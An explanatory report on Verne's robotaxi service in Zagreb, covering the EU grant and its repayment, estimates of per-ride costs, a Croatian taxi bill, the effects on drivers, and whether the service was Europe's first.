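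According to Pejković, the robotaxi service runs entirely on private money, and Verne used its grant from the NPOO, Croatia's EU-funded recovery plan, only to develop the two-seater. That is plausible, since the service uses a different car, an Arcfox, and another company's driving system. But the same company and managers run both projects, and public money for the two-seater left Verne with more private money for everything else. The grant therefore probably helped the robotaxi service indirectly.

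### What the grant was for

Croatia first planned to give the project €200 million, according to Just Auto's *Croatian robotaxi project wins EU grant*. The European Commission has to approve large state subsidies to companies, and on 25 May 2023 it approved a smaller sum, €179,499,215 according to the Polish version of its official notice, European Commission's *Przypadki, wobec których Komisja nie wnosi sprzeciwu* (2024).

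Agence Europe's *European Commission approves a €179.5 million Croatian aid measure* reported that the direct grant would cover almost 45% of the project's eligible costs. Those costs therefore came to about €400 million, and the company would have had to find the other €220 million itself. By October 2026 it had raised only about €150 million for all its activities, so even with the full grant it could not have carried out the whole project as planned.

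The grant supported research and development. European Commission's *Research, development and production of new mobility vehicles and supporting infrastructure* describes the phase it paid for as the completion of a first prototype and the start of work on verification prototypes, the later test cars that engineers use to check a design. But the project's goals went well beyond prototypes. Verne listed them on 1 September 2026, two days after the project ended, in a statement that appears in Glas Slavonije's *Verne* (2026):

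| Goal | Position on 1 September, according to Verne |
|---|---|
| Deliver the verification prototypes | Authorities had confirmed it |
| Test them | Authorities had confirmed it |
| Adopt rules on autonomous driving | Authorities had confirmed it |
| Issue 50,000 free ride vouchers to people with disabilities | Under review |
| Produce driverless cars adapted for passengers with disabilities | Under review |
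| Build and operate specialised infrastructure | Under review |

Only parliament and the government could adopt the rules, so Verne can't take all the credit for that goal. The three goals under review are the ones that would have given the public something to use.

The vouchers were for rides in fully autonomous vehicles, and Verne had not opened any driverless rides to the public when the project ended. Verne could have issued the vouchers anyway, but at its average of 27 rides a day between April and October, it would have needed about five years to provide 50,000 rides, even if it carried no other customers.

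On 8 April, the day the paid service began, Glas Slavonije reported that Verne's request to postpone the grant project had succeeded. Croatia had another chance to change the project's goals in July, when it asked the EU to revise its recovery plan. The European Commission's *Prijedlog provedbene odluke Vijeća o izmjeni Provedbene odluke od 28. srpnja 2021* (2026) lists more than 30 measures that Croatia wanted to change, and the robotaxi project is not among them. Earlier revisions, in 2023 and 2025, may have changed it.

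The Recursive criticizes Verne for buying its driving system from another company, arguing that the promise to develop the technology itself was one of the main reasons it won EU money. The Recursive accepts that buying made sense, because Rimac's experience is in cars and batteries, not machine learning. It says the decision to buy was announced in 2025, but Mobileye was already the intended supplier in June 2024, about a year after the EU approved the grant.

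Research grants are partly meant to fund projects that may fail, and a company that finds a better supplier should not have to continue with a worse plan. The stronger criticism is that the public paid an advance for a Croatian robotaxi, but three years later the robotaxis in Zagreb were Chinese and the Croatian one had no launch date.

### How much Verne has to repay

Verne received only half of the grant, as an advance of €89.7 million paid in July 2023 by SAFU, the Croatian agency that manages EU-funded contracts. Verne then had to justify the advance by submitting eligible costs. On 31 August 2026, SAFU said it had accepted €17.1 million of costs, of which the grant covered €8.77 million, in answers published in Glas Slavonije's *Što se događa s Rimčevim projektom robotaksija?* (2026). After three years, Verne had therefore justified just under a tenth of the advance.

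It is unclear why the accepted costs were so low. Verne may have spent much more and not yet claimed it, SAFU may have rejected some claims, or Verne may have kept much of the money in the bank. Pejković's statement that the money went only to the two-seater doesn't explain the low figure, because it describes what the money was spent on, not how much was spent.

Under the contract, Verne must repay any part of the advance that it fails to justify. SAFU can also take back more money if the project missed its goals, which is called a financial correction, or end the contract and recover everything Verne received. SAFU stressed that Verne would not automatically have to repay the whole advance.

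On 1 September Verne offered to repay all €89.7 million if the review found that it had not fully met its obligations. It submitted its final claim on 29 September, the last day allowed, and did not ask for any costs.

News reports then disagreed about what this meant. HRT's *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026) reported that Verne would return the whole sum, and attributed that interpretation to SAFU. But Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne predao završni zahtjev bez novih troškova* (2026) and tportal's *SAFU potvrdio ključan detalj o Rimčevim robotaksijima* (2026) reported that SAFU still had to check the documents before it could name an amount. Two weeks later, Pejković also said the amount was undecided.

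If the final claim added no costs and SAFU accepted no others in September, €80.9 million of the advance remains unjustified, and Verne has to return it however SAFU judges the results. That judgement affects only the other €8.77 million, so the repayment should be between €80.9 million and €89.7 million. SAFU does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

A repayment of that size would equal more than half of all the private money Verne has raised. If Verne has already spent the advance, it may have to use part of its next investment round to repay the state instead of expanding to new cities. But Verne has had the €89.7 million for over three years. Borrowing that much at 4% interest would have cost about €11 million, so Verne benefits from the advance even if it returns all of it, unless SAFU also charges interest.

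The repayment may not help other Croatian projects much. Finance minister Tomislav Ćorić highly praised Mate Rimac's idea but said he did not know the project's details. IntelliNews' *Croatia's robotaxi project faces scrutiny over €89.7mn EU funding* (2026) reported that he was unsure whether the government could still use the money elsewhere, because the deadline for meeting the recovery plan's goals had passed on 31 August. The EU pays Croatia for reaching those goals, so missing one could also reduce its funding.

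### What a ride costs

Verne has not published its costs, but a rough calculation shows which ones matter most.

If a worker costs w euros an hour and each car completes r rides an hour, putting an operator in every car costs w/r euros per ride. A remote worker who watches k cars costs w/(kr) euros per ride.

Average gross pay in Croatia was roughly €2,000 a month in 2025. Employers pay another 16.5% for health insurance, and a full-time employee works about 150 hours a month after holidays and sick leave, so an average worker costs about €15 an hour. Pay in Zagreb is higher than the national average, but many drivers earn less than that average. It is unclear what Verne pays its operators. This example uses a 14-hour day and €15 an hour for both operators and remote workers.

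| Rides per car per day | Operator in the car | One remote worker for 10 cars | One remote worker for 30 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | €78 | €7.80 | €2.60 |
| 7 | €30 | €3.00 | €1.00 |
| 14 | €15 | €1.50 | €0.50 |
| 23 | €9.10 | €0.90 | €0.30 |

The top row is based on Verne's average between April and October, and on the assumption that all ten cars were out all day with an operator. If only five went out on a typical day, each would have completed twice as many rides, and the operator would have cost about €39 per ride, still about 20 times the €1.99 fare.

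Removing the operator saves a lot, but at 2.7 rides a day, even one remote worker for ten cars costs almost four times the fare per ride. A company with only ten cars on the road can't have one worker for every 30, and it may need a second person on duty to cover breaks and help when two cars get stuck at once.

Each car costs money whether or not anyone rides in it. If the car and its driving system cost €60,000 and last six years, that is about €27 a day. Assuming another €8 a day for insurance and €15 for cleaning, repairs and parking, the total is about €50 per car per day. The cost of charging depends on the distance driven. A 10-kilometre ride, plus 5 kilometres driven empty, might use 3 kilowatt-hours, which would cost €0.75 at €0.25 per kilowatt-hour.

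| Staff | Rides per car per day | Staff cost per ride | Other costs per ride | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the car | 2.7 | €78 | €19 | €97 |
| Operator in the car | 14 | €15 | €4 | €19 |
| One remote worker for 10 cars | 2.7 | €8 | €19 | €27 |
| One remote worker for 10 cars | 14 | €1.50 | €4.30 | €6 |
| One remote worker for 10 cars | 23 | €0.90 | €2.90 | €4 |

These figures leave out head office, the app, mapping, the people who fetch stranded cars, and any fee Pony.ai charges for its software. They also leave out tax and Uber's share of the fare, which the companies have not disclosed. If Uber kept a quarter, a ride that costs Verne €6 would have to sell for about €8 to break even.

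Different assumptions would change the totals, but two results would still hold. A robotaxi with an operator on board can't be cheaper to run than an equally busy taxi, because it also has a person in the front seat and its equipment is much more expensive. Without an operator, the business depends on keeping the cars busy. Going from 2.7 rides a day to 14 cuts the cost of a driverless ride by more than €20, far more than Verne could save by finding a cheaper car.

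Verne can't do much about this yet. More customers would fill the cars, but Verne has limited access to its app, and a bigger operating area and longer hours would need more testing. The company has sensible reasons to expand slowly, but doing so adds to its costs every month.

### Pony.ai's numbers from Guangzhou

Pony.ai's cars in Guangzhou, a city of almost 19 million people, are much busier. In November 2025 the company announced that its seventh-generation robotaxis there were covering their own costs. Each car averaged 23 orders a day and brought in 299 yuan, or about €36. That is less than €1.60 per ride, so a fare as low as €1.99 is not unreasonable in itself.

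If Pony.ai's claim is right, running one of these cars costs no more than €36 a day, including vehicle wear and remote staff but not the company's research. The Zagreb example comes to about €88 a day for the same number of rides. Lower wages in China explain part of the difference. Pony.ai could also spread its staff over many more cars, and in 2025 it was aiming for one remote worker per 30 cars. It has cut equipment costs too, and says the parts for its driving system cost 70% less than those of the previous generation.

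A robotaxi can pay for itself when nobody sits in the front and passengers use it all day, as in Guangzhou. Verne's service in Zagreb meets neither condition so far. At €1.99 a ride, one of its cars brings in a little over €5 a day from 2.7 rides. Even 23 rides a day would bring in about €46, roughly half of the estimated cost. Verne will probably have to raise its fare, as Pejković said in May that it would, but competition from Zagreb's taxis will limit the increase.

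### The 2026 taxi bill

The Croatian government wants stricter rules for the taxi business. On 26 June 2026, it used an urgent procedure to send parliament a bill, *Prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu* (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, 2026). It is unclear whether parliament had passed it by December.

According to the bill's memorandum, the growth of apps has made prices unclear for taxi passengers and conditions unequal for taxi companies. The bill would require an app to show the maximum price and planned route before the passenger gets in, as the law already requires of robotaxi companies. Taxi companies would still set their own prices, but using a method the transport minister prescribes. Receipts would have to show the parts of the price, such as the starting fee and the rates per kilometre and per minute.

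Drivers would face closer checks. A new driver would need an initial qualification as well as a licence, and a driving ban would count against an applicant. The agency that issues taxi drivers' cards would check throughout the year that each driver's licence was still valid and cancel the card if it was not. If a taxi did not meet certain vehicle rules, its driver could lose the card for a year.

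Taxis would get special number plates, and companies would need a separate permit for each car in each town. Towns would have 30 days instead of 15 to decide on an application, and would have to publish the permits and the vehicles that use them. The police, customs officers and town wardens could inspect taxis.

If Verne's paid rides are legally taxi rides, as seems likely, these rules would apply to them. Every Arcfox would need its own permit and taxi plates, and every safety operator would need a valid card. Zagreb would also have to publish the permits, which would let the public count Verne's cars.

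Most of the new burden would disappear once the operator left the car, because there would be no driver's card for an agency to check or cancel. The bill adds little for robotaxi companies, which need a different licence, though the minister's rulebook would also cover the markings on the outside of their cars. The government is therefore making it slightly harder to run taxis with drivers while it prepares for driverless ones. The bill doesn't seem intended to favour robotaxis, since the memorandum focuses on prices and drivers' qualifications, and robotaxi companies face demanding conditions of their own.

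### Drivers now and later

For now, Verne's service creates more driving-related work than it replaces. Keeping ten cars on the road throughout the service's opening hours would take about 28 full-time operators, if each averages about 35 hours a week after holidays and sick leave. Together they would provide 27 rides a day, which two busy taxi drivers could probably manage.

It is unclear what Zagreb's taxi drivers and their unions think of the service. It provides 27 rides a day, too few for most drivers to notice, and its cars stop at 9 p.m., before the late evening trade. The city's proposed traffic rule would not cap the number of driverless cars, so it gives drivers no particular protection.

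The effect without an operator depends on how many cars there are and how busy they get. Suppose a taxi driver completes 15 rides in a shift:

| Robotaxis | Rides per car per day | Total rides per day | Equivalent taxi shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.7 | 81 | 5 |
| 30 | 23 | 690 | 46 |
| 700 | 23 | 16,100 | about 1,070 |

Verne's target for 2027 is 30 cars, while the 2021 plan had a fleet of 700. Even if the 30 cars were as busy as Pony.ai's in Guangzhou, they would do the work of only 46 drivers a day. A fleet of 700 could change the whole taxi trade. But some passengers would otherwise have taken a tram, driven or stayed at home, so not every ride would replace a taxi ride.

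Drivers could lose income well before anyone loses a job. For example, a driver who earns €16 an hour in fares and spends €6 of that on the car and other fixed costs would keep €10. If robotaxis took a tenth of the rides, fares would fall to €14.40 but costs would stay the same, so the driver would keep €8.40, a 16% cut in pay. Some drivers would then leave, and those who stayed would regain some of the rides they had lost.

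How Uber allocates rides will also affect drivers. Uber is an investor in Verne, and robotaxis need many rides to cover their costs, so Uber has a reason to send customers to them first. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that the average Waymo car on Uber in Austin, Texas, completed more trips a day than over 99% of the city's drivers. This shows that a few robotaxis can take a disproportionate share of rides. It doesn't prove that Uber favours them, because a robotaxi, unlike a person, can work almost around the clock.

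Robotaxis can take those rides even if they charge more. Obi, a company that compares ride prices, collected almost 90,000 price offers in San Francisco in spring 2025. Waymo's rides cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, yet Waymo had plenty of customers. In Wuhan, by contrast, the Chinese company Baidu charged far less for its robotaxis than human drivers did, and in 2024 a local taxi company complained that the robotaxis were taking its drivers' livelihoods.

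None of this measures drivers' pay. A good study would compare their hourly earnings inside and outside a robotaxi area, before and after the cars arrived, because pay can also fall when more drivers join an app or the app changes its rates. Zagreb would be a good place for such a study, since the service is still small and its area has clear limits. Researchers would need earnings data from Uber or the taxi companies, and would have to start collecting it before the driverless rides begin.

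Some new jobs would remain. If one remote worker watched ten cars, a fleet of 30 would need about eight full-time remote workers, compared with 84 safety operators. It would also need people to clean, charge and recover the cars. Croatian law keeps the remote jobs in the country, and taxi drivers already hold the driving licence the work requires. But the fleet would provide far fewer of these jobs than an ordinary taxi fleet provides for drivers.

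Croatia is short of workers, so its economy as a whole can more easily absorb the loss of driving jobs. The country has fewer than four million people, and in 2024 it issued about 200,000 work and residence permits to foreigners, some of whom drive for ride-hailing apps. A Croatian who gives up driving might find another job fairly quickly, but a driver from Nepal or India would have less time to look, because their right to stay usually depends on having work.

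## Whether it was Europe's first

In April 2026 Verne announced Europe's first commercial robotaxi service. In September, Verne and Pony.ai called their test rides without a safety operator "a European first". The April claim is true if Russia is not counted as part of Europe, since the technology company Yandex was charging robotaxi passengers there in 2023. The September claim seems to be true of cars but not of shuttles, because small driverless buses had already carried passengers in France.

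The companies did not define "Europe" or "commercial service". It is easier to check whether passengers paid, who could book, whether passengers could choose a destination within an area, what kind of vehicle the service used, and whether any staff were on board.

### Paid rides in Moscow

Yandex called itself first in Europe almost eight years before Verne did. In August 2018, Yandex (2018) announced a ride-hailing service in Innopolis, a new university town near Kazan. About 100 participants could order one of two cars through a chatbot and travel between set places, such as the stadium and the university. The rides were free, so the service was not commercial. An engineer sat in the passenger seat, so the driver's seat was apparently empty.

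Passengers paid to ride in Yandex's robotaxis in Moscow in June 2023. TASS's *Yandex launches trial of AI-controlled robo-taxi in Moscow neighborhood* gives the fare as a flat 100 roubles, then about $1.23, for any trip within Yasenevo, in the south-west of the city. Adults ordered the cars through Yandex's ordinary app from 7 a.m. to 1 a.m., and a test driver rode along because the law required one. Sohail reported in *Russia's Yandex Says Launches Self-Driving Taxi In Moscow In Test Mode* (2023) that Yandex at first accepted only people who had registered in advance, and that the cars stopped at about 40 points.

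Verne opened a very similar service almost three years after Yandex. It also charged a low flat fare, took its customers from a list and put an operator in every car. It covered a much larger area than Yandex, which kept to one neighbourhood, but Yandex's cars ran four hours longer each day.

The best argument for Verne's claim is that Yandex called its own service a trial. In July 2026 Yandex was still planning a commercial launch in Moscow by the end of the year, according to the city news agency Агентство «Москва», in *«Яндекс» запустил роботакси между своими офисами в Москве*. It wanted 200 robotaxis on the streets by then, half for passengers and half for collecting data. If we go by the companies' own labels, Verne was first even with Russia included. That is a weak basis for the claim, because a company can call almost anything commercial. Verne's €1.99 fare covered a tiny part of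 its costs, and the company was also using the rides to learn.

There appears to have been no earlier paid robotaxi service in Europe outside Russia. Volkswagen's MOIA began carrying selected test passengers in Hamburg in 2025, with a safety driver. Baidu and PostBus, the Swiss post office's bus company, announced a service for eastern Switzerland in October 2025, but planned to test it first and open it by early 2027. WeRide, another Chinese company, supplied the technology for a project in the Furttal, a valley near Zurich, where the public could not book rides until September 2026.

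When its app began offering Verne's cars on 19 August, Uber made the narrower claim that customers in Europe could book an autonomous vehicle through Uber for the first time. AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Verne and Ponyai. launch autonomous rides in Zagreb* repeats this claim. It seems correct, although selected Uber customers in London began riding in Wayve's cars the next day.

### Driverless shuttles in France

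In *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb*, the companies limited their September claim of a "European first" to driverless robotaxi rides with passengers on public roads. Popa left out the word "robotaxi" and wrongly described the rides as the first fully driverless passenger rides anywhere in Europe. Popa also wrote that passengers booked the test rides through Uber, but Poslovni dnevnik and Matanović both reported that neither app offered them.

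The French company EasyMile was the first to offer a fully driverless level 4 shuttle, according to Tech.eu. Its 12-seat EZ10 has run on public roads in Toulouse and several German towns. In 2021 the French authorities allowed an EZ10 to run without an attendant on a route of about 600 metres at a medical campus in Toulouse. WeRide received a similar French permit in 2025 for a shuttle in a business park near Valence.

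These shuttles travel at about the speed of a bicycle and follow a fixed route. A Zagreb test car can drive in ordinary traffic like a taxi, at up to 80 km/h, which is much harder. But the Zagreb tests also used a single route, and the invited passengers could not ask to go anywhere else, so the service was closer to a shuttle's.

Other vehicles had already used European roads with no passengers or staff inside. Einride, a Swedish freight company, sent one across a border in September 2025. Elmo, from Estonia, and Vay, founded in Germany, deliver rental cars empty, but a person drives each car remotely.

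WeRide is the rival most likely to disprove the September claim. In November 2025 it received Swiss permission to run robotaxis in the Furttal with no company staff on board. It is unclear whether WeRide carried passengers that way before Verne did. When the Furttal service opened to the public, the cars had safety drivers.

| Service | Start | Fare | Who could ride | Where it went | Staff on board |
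|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Innopolis | August 2018 | Free | About 100 participants | Set places in the town | Engineer in the passenger seat |
| EasyMile shuttle, Toulouse | 2021 | None apparent | People at the campus | Fixed route | None |
| Yandex, Moscow | June 2023 | 100 roubles | Adults who had registered | About 40 points in one neighbourhood | Test driver |
| Verne, Zagreb | 8 April 2026 | €1.99 | Selected customers | Area of 90 square kilometres | Safety operator |
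| Wayve and Uber, London | 3 September 2026 (paid rides) | Paid | Uber customers | Unclear | Licensed driver |
| Verne and Pony.ai tests | 10 September 2026 | Not commercial | Invited passengers | One 22-kilometre route | None |
| Furttal, Switzerland | 28 September 2026 | Well below taxi fares | The public | The valley | Safety driver |

The answer therefore changes with the definition:

| What counts as first | Who was first |
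|---|---|
| Paid robotaxi rides, including Russia | Yandex, in June 2023 |
| Paid robotaxi rides, excluding Russia | Verne, in April 2026 |
| Passenger rides with no staff on board, including shuttles | A French shuttle, by 2021 |
| Passenger rides with no staff on board, in a car | Apparently Verne and Pony.ai, in September 2026 |
| Paid driverless robotaxi rides | Apparently nobody by early December 2026 |

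In October, after the Zagreb tests had begun, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) still described fully autonomous passenger services as not yet launched in Europe, and suggested that London could be first.

### London and Munich

By then, London had paid robotaxi rides, which Uber and Wayve had begun on 3 September with a person at the wheel. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) has a photograph of the driver with his hands ready to intervene.

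Britain has two legal routes for robotaxi services, as Popa explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Wayve used the older one, and Transport for London licensed its cars as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel and is legally responsible for the whole journey. The newer route, a permit scheme that opened on 15 May, allows trials with or without a safety driver. By early September, no company in London had completed the scheme's first stage.

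Waymo needs the newer route, because it wants to sell rides with nobody at the wheel. It announced its London plans in October 2025. In January it gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as its target, but another of its timetables had a pilot with passengers in April and a commercial service in September. Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, listed the approvals it needed:

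- The Vehicle Certification Agency has to list the car as safe to drive itself in London.
- The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has to issue a permit for the passenger service.
- TfL has to give its consent within six weeks of a formal request from the standards agency.

Waymo had none of them by late August. In July TfL's director of strategy, Christina Calderato, had said, "I do not think we are in a rush to get the guidelines out". In October the London Assembly Transport Committee found that TfL had still not set a date for publishing its guidance on consent. The committee wanted TfL to have the power to license these services itself. It doubted that safety results from American cities would apply on London's streets, and noted that the cars on trial could not carry wheelchairs.

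Waymo missed the September date, and there is no sign that it had opened in London by early December. To meet the later target, it would need all three approvals within four weeks, so it will almost certainly miss that too. It opened in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas within about two weeks in September, so the London delay seems to have more to do with approvals than with Waymo's ability to start a service in a new city.

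Munich is at a much earlier stage. In late August, Waymo planned to start mapping the city within weeks and to test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026) leaves out Zagreb, where Verne had been selling rides for more than four months. Munich could still get the EU's first paid driverless rides, but Verne is well ahead. Waymo had worked on launching in London for over a year without opening there, so a Munich service before late 2027 would be quick.

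### Switzerland, Moscow and the rest

The Furttal service started with three cars after a year of tests (Corriere del Ticino, *Arrivano i robotaxi anche in Svizzera*, 2026). The canton called it Switzerland's first robotaxi service open to the public (Le News, *Switzerland's first robotaxi takes to the road*, 2026). Passengers made about 100 bookings in the first month, which Rychlewska described as brisk use in *Robotaxis im Furttal absolvieren rund 100 Fahrten* (2026). That is about one ride per car per day, compared with an average of 2.7 for Verne's ten cars.

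Swissinfo's *Uber and WeRide to bring self-driving taxis to Zurich* (2026) reported in June that the two companies planned to open another service in Zurich later that year. Gasgoo's *Zurich Gives Green Light to Robotaxis* (2026) called Zurich the pair's second European city, after Madrid. It is unclear whether either service had opened by December. The announcements are weak evidence that they had, because in August WeRide had plans for robotaxis in six EU countries but was not running any of them, according to Dobler's *Bringt WeRide 2027 den ersten Robotaxi nach Dänemark?* (2026). WeRide expected to start in Denmark in 2027.

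By November, Yandex was carrying passengers in two other Moscow districts, Maryino and Lyublino. Passengers had taken just over 1,000 rides at one rouble each, with a test driver at the wheel, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Более тысячи поездок на роботакси совершено в Москве с момента запуска*. It is unclear whether Yandex will meet its end-of-year date for the commercial launch.

### Why Zagreb came early

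Croatia's laws do not explain the April launch well, because judging by the quality of national laws, a German city should have been first. PAVE's *European Autonomous Vehicle Regulatory Landscape*, an undated overview of national rules, describes Croatia's framework as incomplete and testing there as highly restricted. The September tests have made part of this description out of date. The overview rates Germany's framework as one of the most developed, because German law allows level 4 vehicles on defined routes without a safety driver.

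Paid rides with an operator need little new law. In London they ran under private hire rules, and in Zagreb they probably ran under taxi rules. The new Croatian law mattered more in September, because Verne needed the exception for fully automated vehicles to leave the driver's seat empty.

Verne's years of talks with the authorities and its link to Rimac probably made more difference. The state had also paid Verne a large advance for a project whose goals included new rules on self-driving cars. Officials therefore had reasons to want Verne's robotaxis in Zagreb that they would not have had for those of an American company new to the country.

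Zagreb's size may have helped too. Ten cars are unlikely to cause much congestion, and a small capital gains more attention from being first than London would. But size can't be the main reason, because Europe has dozens of cities of similar size without a robotaxi. Being small may have helped Zagreb more by keeping competitors away. Waymo and WeRide chose bigger or richer cities, and no other company appears to have tried to launch in Zagreb.

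Verne's Filip Cindrić suggested to AFP in May that launching such a service was difficult: "If it were that easy, it would already exist in London." Four months later, London had a very similar service. Waymo could perhaps have sold supervised rides there too, but it preferred to wait until it could remove the driver. Verne's lead in April therefore partly reflects its decision to start charging early, as well as its work with the authorities.

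### Where Verne wants to go next

As of early December 2026, Verne's only working service was in Zagreb. The company had apparently not announced a permit or begun road tests in any other city.

At launch, Verne said it had begun discussing permits with 11 cities in the EU, the UK and the Middle East, and was considering more than 30 others, according to The Next Web. The company gave the same numbers in June 2024, when it presented its two-seater and spoke of agreements with 11 cities and negotiations with more than 30. If they are the same cities, none had a public launch date after almost two years of work, and "discussions" sounds less firm than "agreements". In October 2026, tportal reported only that driverless rides might reach some other European cities in the foreseeable future.

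Pony.ai and Uber plan a much larger fleet of more than 2,000 robotaxis across Europe. These will not necessarily all be Verne's, because Pony.ai says its partners can vary by market, and it has already tested cars in Luxembourg with other companies. Verne will have to persuade Pony.ai and Uber to choose it as the local operator in each new city.

Verne's main selling point is its experience with regulators, but its approvals don't carry over to other countries. Croatia cleared the September tests under national rules, so Verne would need new permission to run the same car in Slovenia. A company that is good at getting permits could make money from that, but it would also have to repeat much of the work it did in Zagreb, where the first paid ride came seven years after the project started.
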